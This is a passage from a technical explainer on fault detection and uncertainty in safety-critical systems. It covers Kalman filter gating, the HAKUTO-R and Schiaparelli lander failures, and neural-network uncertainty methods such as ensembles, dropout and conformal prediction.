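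For the design of redundant systems, the more important question is why a single flipped bit could move the elevators at all. Voting and cross-checking exist to prevent this, and going back to older software cannot have changed how particles hit the chip. Daniels (2026), who has written landing-gear software for Airbus aircraft, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the program did not keep spare copies of the critical data. Daniels calls this a guess. It would fit the history of L104, which was meant to protect against loss of control, as the title of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* indicates. The NTSB investigation was still open in May 2026.

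### Learned components and different sensors

Copying a learned component gives even less protection than copying a sensor. If a drone ran its camera network on three computers and fed them the same image, all three would return the same position. That guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake the network has learned. Engineers can instead train three networks from different random starting points, and the disagreement between them is a common measure of uncertainty. But if none of the training images showed a landing pad half covered in snow, all three may mistake the edge of the snow for the edge of the pad.

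Language models have revived the older idea of writing a program many times. They make additional versions easy to produce, and people have started to experiment with generating many from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes them all, there is even less reason to assume that the versions fail independently than there was when 27 students wrote them, since any misconception in the model can end up in every version.

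A sensor that works on a different physical principle is more promising. A radio beacon on the pad would still work in snow, and the metal prongs that Amazon left off the MK30 could register contact with the ground even if rain disrupted the lidar. The drone would then need a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. With only a camera and a beacon, it could detect a fault but not tell which sensor was wrong, so it would have to climb.

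Makers of self-driving cars disagree about whether to supplement cameras with lidar and radar. Waymo's robotaxis use all three, whereas Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Tesla's supporters point out that people drive by sight and that cameras are cheap. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because it's unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Extra sensors can cause errors, as when a radar echo from a bridge makes a car brake unnecessarily. But a car without radar or lidar has no independent measurement to check its cameras against, and fog can obscure the view of all its cameras at once, even if they overlap.

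Supporters of combining several kinds of sensor argue that each has different weaknesses. Lidar provides its own light and measures distance directly, and radar works through fog. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Opening an investigation does not establish that the software was at fault. More sensors also do not remove every common cause of failure. Heavy rain, for example, degrades both cameras and lidar. If a single network combines all the measurements, a gap in its training data can undo the benefit of having three kinds of sensor.

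As of late 2026, Waymo's and Tesla's crash records do not settle the argument over lidar. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in areas the company has mapped in detail, while most cars running Tesla's driving software have a driver who is supposed to step in. It would be more useful to know how often cameras and lidar miss the same obstacle at the same moment, compared with how often each misses one alone.

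## Estimating the machine's state and checking the estimate

Voting requires several sensors that measure the same thing. A drone with a single altimeter can still check its readings, because the drone's last height and speed roughly determine the next one. If the drone was 20.2 m up a tenth of a second ago and is descending at 2 metres per second, the altimeter should now read about 20 m. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines such predictions with sensor readings to estimate the machine's state. Spacecraft have relied on it since the 1960s. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), reports that no failure has ever been attributed to the filter in dozens of Gemini and Apollo-era missions and more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights.

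### Predict, compare, correct

For height alone, the filter stores an estimate *x* and a variance *P*, which is the average squared error that it assumes *x* to have. A variance of 0.25 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 m. In each cycle of the control loop, the filter first predicts. It lowers *x* by the distance the drone should have descended and adds a small amount *Q* to *P*, to allow for gusts and anything else that the prediction leaves out. It then compares the prediction with the altimeter reading *z*. The difference, ν = *z* − *x*, is the innovation. Finally, it corrects the estimate by a fraction *K* of the innovation, called the gain:

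*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new *x* = *x* + *K*ν

new *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*

Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 20 m with a variance of 0.25 m², and the altimeter, whose error variance *R* is also 0.25 m², reads 20.4 m. The gain *K* is then 0.5, so the new estimate is 20.2 m. Its variance is 0.125 m², half that of either source. If the altimeter were much less precise, *K* would be close to zero and the reading would hardly change the estimate.

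The formulas for *K* and *P* contain no readings, so the filter would compute the same variance, 0.125, even after a reading of 23 m, which plainly disagrees with the prediction. The variance depends on the values engineers chose for *Q*, *R* and the initial *P*, and is only as accurate as those choices. If they set *Q* to zero, the gain falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, and by the hundredth reading, ten seconds later, it is about 1%, so the altimeter has almost no influence on the estimate.

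Real machines track many quantities at once, so matrices replace the single numbers. Most also use the extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships with straight lines and can become overconfident as a result. Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook explains that when a very precise reading arrives while the estimate is still poor, the stated variance can shrink faster than the actual error. The filter then begins to ignore new readings, even if the innovations are large. Space Shuttle engineers countered this by reducing the gain in such situations, and Artemis I flew with the same technique. The lower gain makes the filter take longer to settle.

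### Rejecting an implausible reading

Because altimeters fail, most filters test a reading before using it. The test uses the innovation ν, which is the reading minus the filter's prediction. If the filter's assumptions hold, ν has variance *S* = *P* + *R*, where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the sensor noise. The normalised squared innovation, ν²/*S*, then averages 1 and exceeds 10.83 only about once in 1,000 readings. When the drone's filter predicts 20 m and the altimeter reads 23 m, ν is 3 and *S* is 0.5, so ν²/*S* is 18. This is above 10.83, so the filter rejects the reading and keeps its estimate of 20 m. Without the test, it would have moved its estimate to 21.5 m, which is wrong whether the drone is at 20 m or 23 m.

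The test also discards some good readings. At ten readings a second, a limit of 10.83 rejects a good one about every 100 seconds, which does little harm. A stricter limit can make the estimate much less accurate. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) simulated a tracking filter whose sensor never failed. A test designed to accept 95% of readings raised the average position error by about two-thirds, although this figure varied widely between runs.

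The test can miss a fault that develops slowly. Suppose *Q* is 0.01 and the drone's filter has settled, so that its gain is about 0.18. If the altimeter then drifts upwards by 5 cm per reading, the innovation levels off at about 0.28 m, far below the 1.8 m at which the test would now reject a reading. After five seconds, the altimeter is off by 2.5 m and the estimate by more than 2 m, and the test has not rejected any readings.

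A more dangerous weakness of the test is that a large innovation shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree, not which one is wrong. Suppose the altimeter's 23 m reading was right. The filter continues without the altimeter, and its estimate stays 3 m too low because the true height and the estimate fall at the same speed. If *P* grows by 0.01 per step, so does *S*, and 9/*S* drops below 10.83 at step 34, after 3.4 seconds. The filter then accepts the altimeter again and corrects most of its error. But if *P* doesn't grow, 9/*S* stays at 18 and the filter never accepts another reading, so the estimated height reaches zero while the drone is still 3 m up.

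### Checking the stated variance

Engineers can check a filter for overconfidence before it flies. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on tuning Kalman filters, describes the two standard checks. The first uses simulations, where the true state is known. For the drone's height, engineers divide the squared error of the estimate by *P*, the variance the filter calculates for that error, and average the result over many simulated descents. The average should be 1. An average of 4 would mean that the drone's real errors are twice as large as *P* implies, and an average well below 1 would mean that the filter is underconfident. For a filter that tracks several quantities, the average should equal the number of quantities.

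The second check uses the normalised squared innovation. It doesn't require knowing the true state, so engineers can run it on real flight logs or during a flight. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages this value over a window of recent readings, which can expose a problem that testing single readings misses. If the innovations have twice the variance the filter expects, 98% of them still pass the single-reading limit of 10.83, but the average over 50 readings will be about 2. In a sound filter, that average would exceed 1.5 only about 1% of the time. Drone operators can see a related ratio in the logs of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, a ratio above 1 means the filter is rejecting a sensor, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

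Neither version of the innovation check can detect a constant error. If the altimeter always reads 2 m too high, the estimate also settles 2 m too high, and the innovations look normal.

The check is also misleading if engineers apply it only to readings that the filter accepted. For a sensor that measures two quantities and a test that accepts 95% of readings, Or calculated that the check's average over accepted readings is 1.685 instead of 2. An engineer who doesn't allow for this will conclude that the sensor is more precise than it is, and will lower *R*. In Or's simulation, automatic tuning of this kind put the sensor's variance at 80% of its true value. This made the test stricter, so it accepted 91.0% of readings instead of 93.6%, though every reading was sound. With the drone's looser limit, the bias would be only about 1%. But if the filter's height estimate is so wrong that it rejects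 every reading, a monitor that counts only accepted readings has no data that could trigger an alarm.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

This kind of lockout destroyed the Japanese company ispace's first lunar lander. HAKUTO-R began its descent from about 100 km early on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It estimated its altitude from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and checked the estimate with a laser rangefinder. ispace's engineers told SpaceNews and other outlets at a briefing that the two agreed at first. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly measured a sudden rise in altitude.

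According to ispace, the software compared this reading with its estimate, treated the discrepancy as a sensor fault and rejected the rangefinder's altitude data from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second in an upright position, as it should have before touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It descended slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. The crater rim accounts for 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace did not explain the rest in its announcement, but an inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it, and that may have contributed.

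Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rejection rule was a deliberate protection against a failed sensor. On ispace's second attempt, in June 2025, the rangefinder did malfunction. Valid measurements came too late for the lander to slow down, and ispace (2025) traced the crash to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the guidance software. A rule that accepted every rangefinder reading would therefore not have been safe either.

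The rule also suited ispace's original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. The company moved the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, to make the mission more valuable to itself and its customers. It chose the final target only a month before the December 2022 launch, according to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration. ispace had run many landing simulations, but it concluded that they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace took the blame because its own requirements had shaped that software.

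### Schiaparelli

The European lander Schiaparelli crashed even though it had a rule for readmitting a suspect sensor. Its radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software calculated the lander's tilt by adding up rotation measurements from an inertial measurement unit, then multiplied the radar distance by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. An error in the tilt therefore caused an error in the altitude.

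*EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry report, traces the error to the opening of the parachute on 19 October 2016. The lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second and briefly turned faster than its inertial unit could measure, so the unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the highest measurable rate. It added up a steady turn in one direction, although the lander was swinging back and forth, and its attitude estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down. The engineers had believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer, and nobody had measured its duration when the unit was delivered.

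The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees, and the radar worked normally when it came on 56 seconds after the parachute had opened. But the software wrongly estimated that the lander was tilted 165 degrees from vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km. The software compared the radar data with the inertial estimate, and this check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had decided that the software should then use the radar anyway, since the lander could not land without it. They had considered only radar faults as a reason for the check to fail, so the software combined a correct distance with the wrong attitude.

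The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters fired two seconds later. According to ESA, they were meant to run for 30 seconds, but the software decided when to stop them based on the lander's energy, which it calculated from speed and altitude. The large negative altitude made the energy negative, so the software shut the thrusters down after three seconds, as soon as the control logic allowed. Schiaparelli then fell for about 34 seconds and struck Mars at roughly 150 metres per second.

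Both landers had a working sensor and a wrong estimate, and when the two disagreed, the software rejected the sensor's readings as faulty. HAKUTO-R's software never used them again. Schiaparelli's resumed using them after five seconds but kept the faulty attitude estimate that had caused the disagreement.

### Designing for a wrong estimate

The simplest protection is to set limits on the estimate. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checking that the altitude is never negative, that the lander's downward acceleration does not exceed gravity, and that the altitude does not go from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Such checks need only a few lines of code, but a badly chosen limit creates a new hazard. A general limit on how fast the altitude may change would have rejected HAKUTO-R's correct readings at the crater rim, just as its actual rule did. A limit is safer if no terrain or manoeuvre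 can break it. For example, no lander can be below the ground or keep descending for minutes after reaching the surface.

Engineers also need to plan what the machine should do when a check fails. Schiaparelli's software correctly detected the contradiction but had no useful response. According to the inquiry, the lander might still have been able to land, for instance by using the radar to work out its tilt. The radar echoes alone were evidence that it wasn't upside down. But every backup mode needs its own design and tests, and money was so short that the project had already given up redundant electronics.

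To check whether the estimate or the sensor is wrong, the software needs something else to compare them with. Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook recommends keeping a backup estimate that new readings do not alter, which the software can use to detect a fault or restart the filter. It also recommends a way to reset the variance while keeping the estimate, in case the filter starts rejecting good readings because its variance is too small. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe did something similar. At each weekly update, its navigation software kept the last orbit estimate as a starting point but discarded the stated uncertainty, because simulations had shown that the old uncertainty could constrain the new solution too tightly.

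A reset is riskier for a drone about to land. If its software raised *P* from 0.25 to 4, the reading of 23 m would score only 2.1 and pass the test. The gain would be 0.94, and the estimate would jump to 22.8 m. This corrects the estimate if the altimeter is right, but adds almost all of the altimeter's error to it if the altimeter is broken. The software should look for other evidence before resetting *P*, such as the apparent size of the pad in the camera image.

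Letting the variance grow until the filter readmits the sensor avoids a sudden reset. In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a discussion on the forum for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, a user worried that a drifted filter would reject valid satellite positions for ever. The reply was that repeated rejections increase the variance, which widens the range of acceptable readings. This rule cannot distinguish a recovered sensor from a broken one. At step 34, the filter would also readmit an altimeter stuck 3 m too high, and the first accepted reading would move the drone's estimate by 2.1 m. A growth rate that suits small errors is also far too slow for large ones. If the variance grew by 0.01 per step, the drone's filter would need 96 days to accept a discrepancy of 3 km.

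A filter can also reduce the influence of a suspicious reading without discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this with measurements from a neural network that estimates how one spacecraft has moved relative to another. If the normalised squared innovation is above the limit, the filter divides it by the limit and multiplies the measurement's variance by the result. For the drone, this ratio is 18/10.83, or 1.66, so *R* rises from 0.25 to 0.42 and the reading of 23 m moves the estimate by 1.1 m instead of 1.5 m. A single bad reading can therefore still shift the estimate, which rejecting it would have prevented. The method would not have prevented the loss of HAKUTO-R either, because the correction shrinks as the discrepancy grows. With the drone's variances, a reading that was 3 km off would move the estimate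 by about 2 mm.

A machine can also run several filters side by side to delay deciding which source is wrong. The PX4 autopilot can run one for each combination of inertial unit and compass, and it selects the filter whose data are the most consistent. A single filter whose sensors the autopilot chooses in advance is protected against a sensor that stops sending data, but has little protection against one that sends wrong data. An older Chinese edition of PX4's manual, *使用 ECL EKF*, describes a set of small filters that estimate the drone's heading without the compass. If navigation fails after take-off and the heading looks suspect, the autopilot uses their combined estimate to reset the main filter.

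Running several filters takes more computing power. With up to four inertial units and four compasses, PX4 could in theory run 16 filters, but its developers found that the processor they tested could comfortably run four. As with voting, filters that share a faulty sensor can all produce the same wrong value. The approach works best when the hypotheses lead to different predictions. If HAKUTO-R had carried one estimate that ignored the rangefinder and another that used it, the first would have predicted contact with the ground within moments of its altitude reaching zero. The lack of contact would then have been grounds for switching to the second.

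Even with these protections, engineers need to repeat the tests when the plan changes. HAKUTO-R's rejection rule became dangerous when the landing site moved, much as the code from Ariane 4 did when it flew on Ariane 5. New simulations help only if they include the new hazard. Schiaparelli's engineers had simulated many descents with random variations, but their parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy at supersonic speed. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute's opening with a more detailed model, and the lander turned too fast for its inertial unit in a substantial number of runs. The inquiry therefore recommended adding worst-case analysis, in which engineers combine the most unfavourable conditions and check whether the software can handle them.

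That takes time and money. After its second crash, ispace expected new landing sensors and more extensive testing to add as much as 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions. Mars missions also face time pressure because a launch window opens only every 26 months. The inquiry found that the rush to meet the 2016 window had encouraged shortcuts in the software meant to detect faults and recover from them.

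## Getting an error estimate from a neural network

To weigh a camera measurement against other sensors, a Kalman filter needs the measurement's error variance, *R*. Engineers can measure an altimeter's *R* on the ground, and roughly the same value applies on every flight. But when a neural network makes the measurement from a camera image, the error depends on the image. It might be a few centimetres for a clean pad in sunlight and more than a metre for a pad half covered in snow, so the network has to supply a new error estimate with each image. There are several ways to get this estimate, and Deglurkar and colleagues note that designers tend to choose among them by rule of thumb.

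### Scores that look like probabilities

Many networks already output a score that resembles a confidence. A network that sorts images into "pad" and "no pad" computes a number for each class, then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total. Numbers of 4 and 0 become scores of 0.98 and 0.02. This step makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that the network is right 98% of the time when its score is 0.98. Training also encourages overconfidence, because a network that already classifies all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing the scores of the correct classes closer to 1. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn that the scores of object detectors often overstate or understate the real uncertainty.

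Engineers check scores with a reliability diagram. They group test images by score and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average score. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images have an average score of 0.99 and the network gets 95% of them right, while the other 200 have an average score of 0.70 and it gets 60% right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

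A network could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same score, equal to the network's overall accuracy, but the drone could not then tell a good image from a bad one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day of the year. The paper therefore also measures sharpness, which for a position estimate means how small the stated errors are.

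### Training a network to output its error

The cheapest method is to give the network a second output. Besides the position μ, it produces a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

½ ln σ² + (*y* − μ)² / 2σ²

where *y* is the true position. The first term penalises a large σ and the second penalises a σ that is too small for the actual error. If the network is off by 0.4 m, this loss is 5.7 for a σ of 0.1 m, −0.4 for 0.4 m and 0.7 for 2 m. The network therefore learns to output a large σ for the kinds of image on which it tends to make large errors.

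*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a paper from an Airbus-led project, adds outputs of this kind to a network that locates the corners of a runway. The researchers froze the original network, so its positions stayed the same, and trained only the new parts. The new parts increased computation by 4 to 16% in tests on everyday photographs. On ordinary landing images, the estimated errors matched the actual errors well. The match was worse for the aircraft's position, which the system calculates from the corners, partly because that calculation assumes the camera's mounting and lens are known exactly.

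The network failed in several frames taken in fog at Charlotte Douglas airport. It had learned its variances from errors on familiar images, and they did not consistently reveal these failures.

A Kalman filter can turn such a failure into a confident error. Suppose the drone's filter has correctly predicted the pad's position with a variance of 0.25 m², and snow shifts the network's measurement by 1.5 m. If the network outputs a typical error of 0.1 m, the normalised squared innovation is 1.5²/0.26, or 8.7. This is below the limit of 10.83, so the filter accepts the measurement and moves its estimate by 1.44 m. If the network had output a typical error of 1.5 m, the estimate would have moved by only 0.15 m.

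### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

Other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by considering many networks that fit the training data about equally well. The most direct method measures how much predictions differ across an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The total variance is the average of the variances the networks output plus the variance of their position estimates. Suppose four networks each output a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If their estimates of the pad's position are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the combined standard deviation is 0.12 m. If an unusual image changes the estimates to −0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4 m, it rises to 0.73 m. Four networks need about four times the training, memory and computation of one, and the method fails when they all make the same mistake.

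Dropout needs only one network. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units stay on after training. To get an error estimate, engineers keep switching units off at random, process the same image several times and measure the spread of the answers. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used 20 passes per image. At that rate, a drone that processes ten images a second needs 200 passes a second, which leaves at most 5 milliseconds for each if they run one after another. The networks that remain when units are switched off also tend to resemble one another, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work that blamed this for dropout's poor calibration.

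A Laplace approximation also starts from a single trained network. It measures how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the network's weights (its learned numbers) move from their trained values. If a weight can change a lot without worsening the fit, the data have not determined it well. The method describes the plausible weights with a bell curve and works out how much the network's answer varies across that curve. A full description needs a number for every pair of weights, about 60 trillion for a modest network of 11 million weights, so engineers often apply the method only to the last layer or treat the weights as independent. The curve covers only weights near one solution, whereas an ensemble can contain quite different solutions.

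A method may also train quickly but predict slowly. In a small one-dimensional test in *DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024), the Laplace approximation trained about five times faster than an ensemble but took about 30 times as long to make predictions.

### Comparisons under changed conditions

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained image classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They tested the classifiers on clean photographs, heavily corrupted versions and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds. For the house numbers, they set a score threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs and counted how many house numbers also passed.

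| | One network | Dropout, 4 passes | Ensemble of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error, clean | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| House numbers accepted | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| Training time | 15 min | 18 min | 75 min |

The ensemble had the lowest calibration error in both tests, but its calibration error was about 30 times higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. It classified 57.5% of the corrupted images correctly. If its calibration error on those images was entirely due to overconfidence, its average confidence score was about 78%. An engineer who tested it only on clean images would not have seen this problem.

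Ensembles don't always give the best error estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared the methods on networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten was more accurate but badly overconfident, while dropout gave conservative, well-calibrated bounds and took a tenth of the computation to train. The test varied only two design parameters, which may have left little room for the ten networks' predictions to differ.

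*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) supports that explanation. When the test data differed strongly from the training data, the correlation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error was 0.83. When the difference was moderate or mild, the correlation was about 0.04, apparently because the five networks had converged on nearly the same solution. Dropout's correlation was between 0.21 and 0.45 in all three cases. An ensemble can therefore fail to detect a small change in conditions that makes its answers worse.

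A variance output learns from familiar errors and an ensemble reacts to unfamiliar inputs, so Ataei and Dhiman combined them. In their one-dimensional test, a variance output trained on the errors of a finished network had a calibration error of 0.07 inside the training range and 0.24 outside it. A type of ensemble had errors of 0.49 inside and 0.20 outside, and the combination had 0.07 and 0.08. It is unclear how much of this carries over to camera images. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the standard methods each capture only some of the sources of epistemic uncertainty and attribute part of it to noise, so they underestimate it.

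### Detecting unfamiliar input

A detector can try to flag an image as out of distribution instead of estimating an error, so that the drone can climb away. One common type flags an image when the network's highest score is low. Another measures how far the network's features, the numbers in its last layers that summarise the image, lie from those of the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither type can be reliable. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn the features that distinguish a dog from both, so a dog can produce ordinary truck features and a high truck score. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the distance detector ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Across 14 larger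 classifiers, score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this, because uncertainty about the network's weights shrinks as the training set grows, even if the new data contain nothing like the unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues tested a Laplace approximation, more training data made detection worse.

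Their strongest examples involve new kinds of object, but at dusk the drone's camera still shows a pad. Its designers would rather the network find the pad than flag the light as unfamiliar. These two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of unrelated images, its accuracy on altered but recognisable images fell by more than 10%.

A detector can also check the network's output against facts that the network never learned. Valentin and colleagues adapted a check from satellite navigation receivers, which compare their satellites' signals with one another. Their software calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best explain the detected runway corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If the detected corners are too far from these places, given their estimated errors, the software rejects them because they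 don't fit the runway's known shape. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and solving for position and attitude uses six, which leaves only two for the check. The check misses an error that shifts all four corners in a way that matches a different aircraft position.

### Distinguishing a bad sensor from a changed world

An uncertainty alarm is more useful if it indicates what has gone wrong. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. They added noise to the sensor readings, doubled the cube's mass, or did both. One alarm measured how far the readings were from those in normal operation. The other used an ensemble of five networks to predict how the readings would change after each command, then compared the prediction with the actual change, much as a Kalman filter computes its innovation. They trained these networks on noisy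 inputs with noise-free targets so that sensor noise alone would rarely trigger the second alarm.

The software responded to the alarm for bad readings by averaging five new ones, and to the alarm for a changed cube by weakening the commands by 30%. The table gives the share of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

| Response | Sensor noise | Doubled mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
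| Both remedies after either alarm | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Only the matching remedy | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavier cube, applying both remedies was slightly worse than doing nothing, because the software tampered with readings that were already good.

The absolute figures are too optimistic for a real arm. Each of the five fresh readings was the simulator's exact state plus new noise, and a real arm has no access to its exact state. Averaging would also not remove a constant sensor error. The gap between the last two rows is better evidence, since both used the same artificial repair.

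Kumar and colleagues also found that an alarm whose threshold was set on recorded data went off in more than 98% of time steps during normal operation. Prediction errors were five to ten times larger once the arm was acting on its own observations, so the team had to reset the threshold using a short run of the complete system. Alarms that cover a whole robot task have the same problem.

### A bound from past errors

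Split conformal prediction works with any network and doesn't assume that its errors follow a bell curve. Engineers fly *n* calibration landings that played no part in training, record the network's position error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They assume that these errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the *k*th smallest past error is at least *k*/(*n* + 1). To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, engineers take error number

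*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine landings and α = 0.1, *k* is 9, so the largest of the nine errors is a 90% bound.

Suppose the error of the drone's pad detector is allowed to exceed its bound once in 1,000 landings. With 999 calibration landings, *k* is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the bound is the largest error seen. With 1,999 landings, the bound would be the second largest error. With fewer than 999, *k* would be larger than *n* and there would be no finite bound. Fifty images from one descent don't count as fifty landings, because they share the same pad, light and weather. For the integrity risk of 2 in 10 million that satellite landing systems must meet, engineers would need at least 4,999,999 landings.

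The basic method gives every landing the same bound. If the largest of the 999 errors was 1.3 m, the method could never guarantee that the drone was within 1.0 m of the centre, so the drone would never land. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each error by the network's σ for it and ranking the ratios. If the largest ratio is 4, a landing with a σ of 0.1 m has a bound of 0.4 m and one with a σ of 0.5 m has a bound of 2 m. The guarantee still holds if the σ values are poor, but the bounds are less useful.

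Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to two networks that draw a box around the runway. The box has to contain the whole runway, because later software crops the image to the box and looks for the runway's corners. They enlarged the boxes by an amount based on past errors, allowing each of the four sides a quarter of the total failure rate. They aimed for 70% of the boxes to contain the runway, and between 73.9% and 77.1% did. The enlargement averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. This confirms that the method works on runway images, but a landing system would need a far lower failure rate than the 30% allowed here.

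### What the guarantee averages over

The figure of one in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of calibration landings that engineers might have flown. They fly only one set, and its errors may be unusually small. If all 999 errors fall below the level that the detector's error exceeds once in 1,000 landings in the long run, the largest of them is too small a bound. The probability of this is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, if the errors are independent.

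Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) showed the effect on images of human tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. The target rate was 90%, but 19% of the calibration sets of ten images led to a rate below 85%. With 200 images per set, such shortfalls disappeared.

Engineers can choose which ranked error to use as the bound so that it is probably adequate for the set they have. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this, but assumes that the errors are independent and come from one distribution, which is stricter than exchangeability. To be 95% sure that the error of the drone's detector exceeds the bound at most once in 1,000 landings, engineers would need 2,995 landings and would again use the largest error.

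The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions, so the bound could still fail far more often at dusk than in daylight, like the drone's 90% bounds in the earlier example. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that a bound that provably held for every possible image would be too wide to be useful.

Engineers can instead calculate a separate bound for each group of landings. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) notes that this leaves a smaller calibration set for each group. The drone would need 999 landings at dusk, or about 9,990 in total if dusk landings remain a tenth of the sample. Engineers must also choose the groups in advance, and the drone must be able to recognise which one applies. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that can reveal overlooked groups.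 Engineers train a second model to predict where the bounds will fail. If its predictions are better than assuming the same failure rate everywhere, the bounds fail more often in some conditions than in others.

None of these guarantees limits how far an error can exceed the bound. The one landing in 1,000 whose error exceeds a bound of 0.9 m could be off by 1 m or by 10 m.

### When conditions change

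If the drone moves to a snowier city, the next landing is no longer exchangeable with the calibration landings, and the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy, which works only if the calibration set includes some snowy landings, is to give more weight to the landings that resemble the new conditions. For example, if dusk landings rise from 10% to 50% of the total, each dusk landing in the calibration set counts five times and each daylight landing about 0.56 times. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of landing has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies as the main practical obstacle, especially with data as complex as images.

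Adaptive versions do not need this knowledge. They widen the bound after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near the target. However, they need the true error after every landing, and they cannot respond to a change until a miss occurs. This suits forecasting better than landing a drone, which may crash on the landing that reveals the change. At a target of one miss in 1,000, misses are also so rare that they provide little information for adjusting the bound.

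*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to widen the bound beforehand, assuming the change stays below a stated size. Suppose the new city can raise the probability of any event by at most one in 2,000. A bound that the detector's error exceeded once in 2,000 landings in the old city would then still meet the target of one in 1,000, but setting that bound takes 1,999 calibration landings. If the change could be twice as large, no finite bound would be certain to meet the target. Engineers would have to justify the assumed size without having seen the new conditions.

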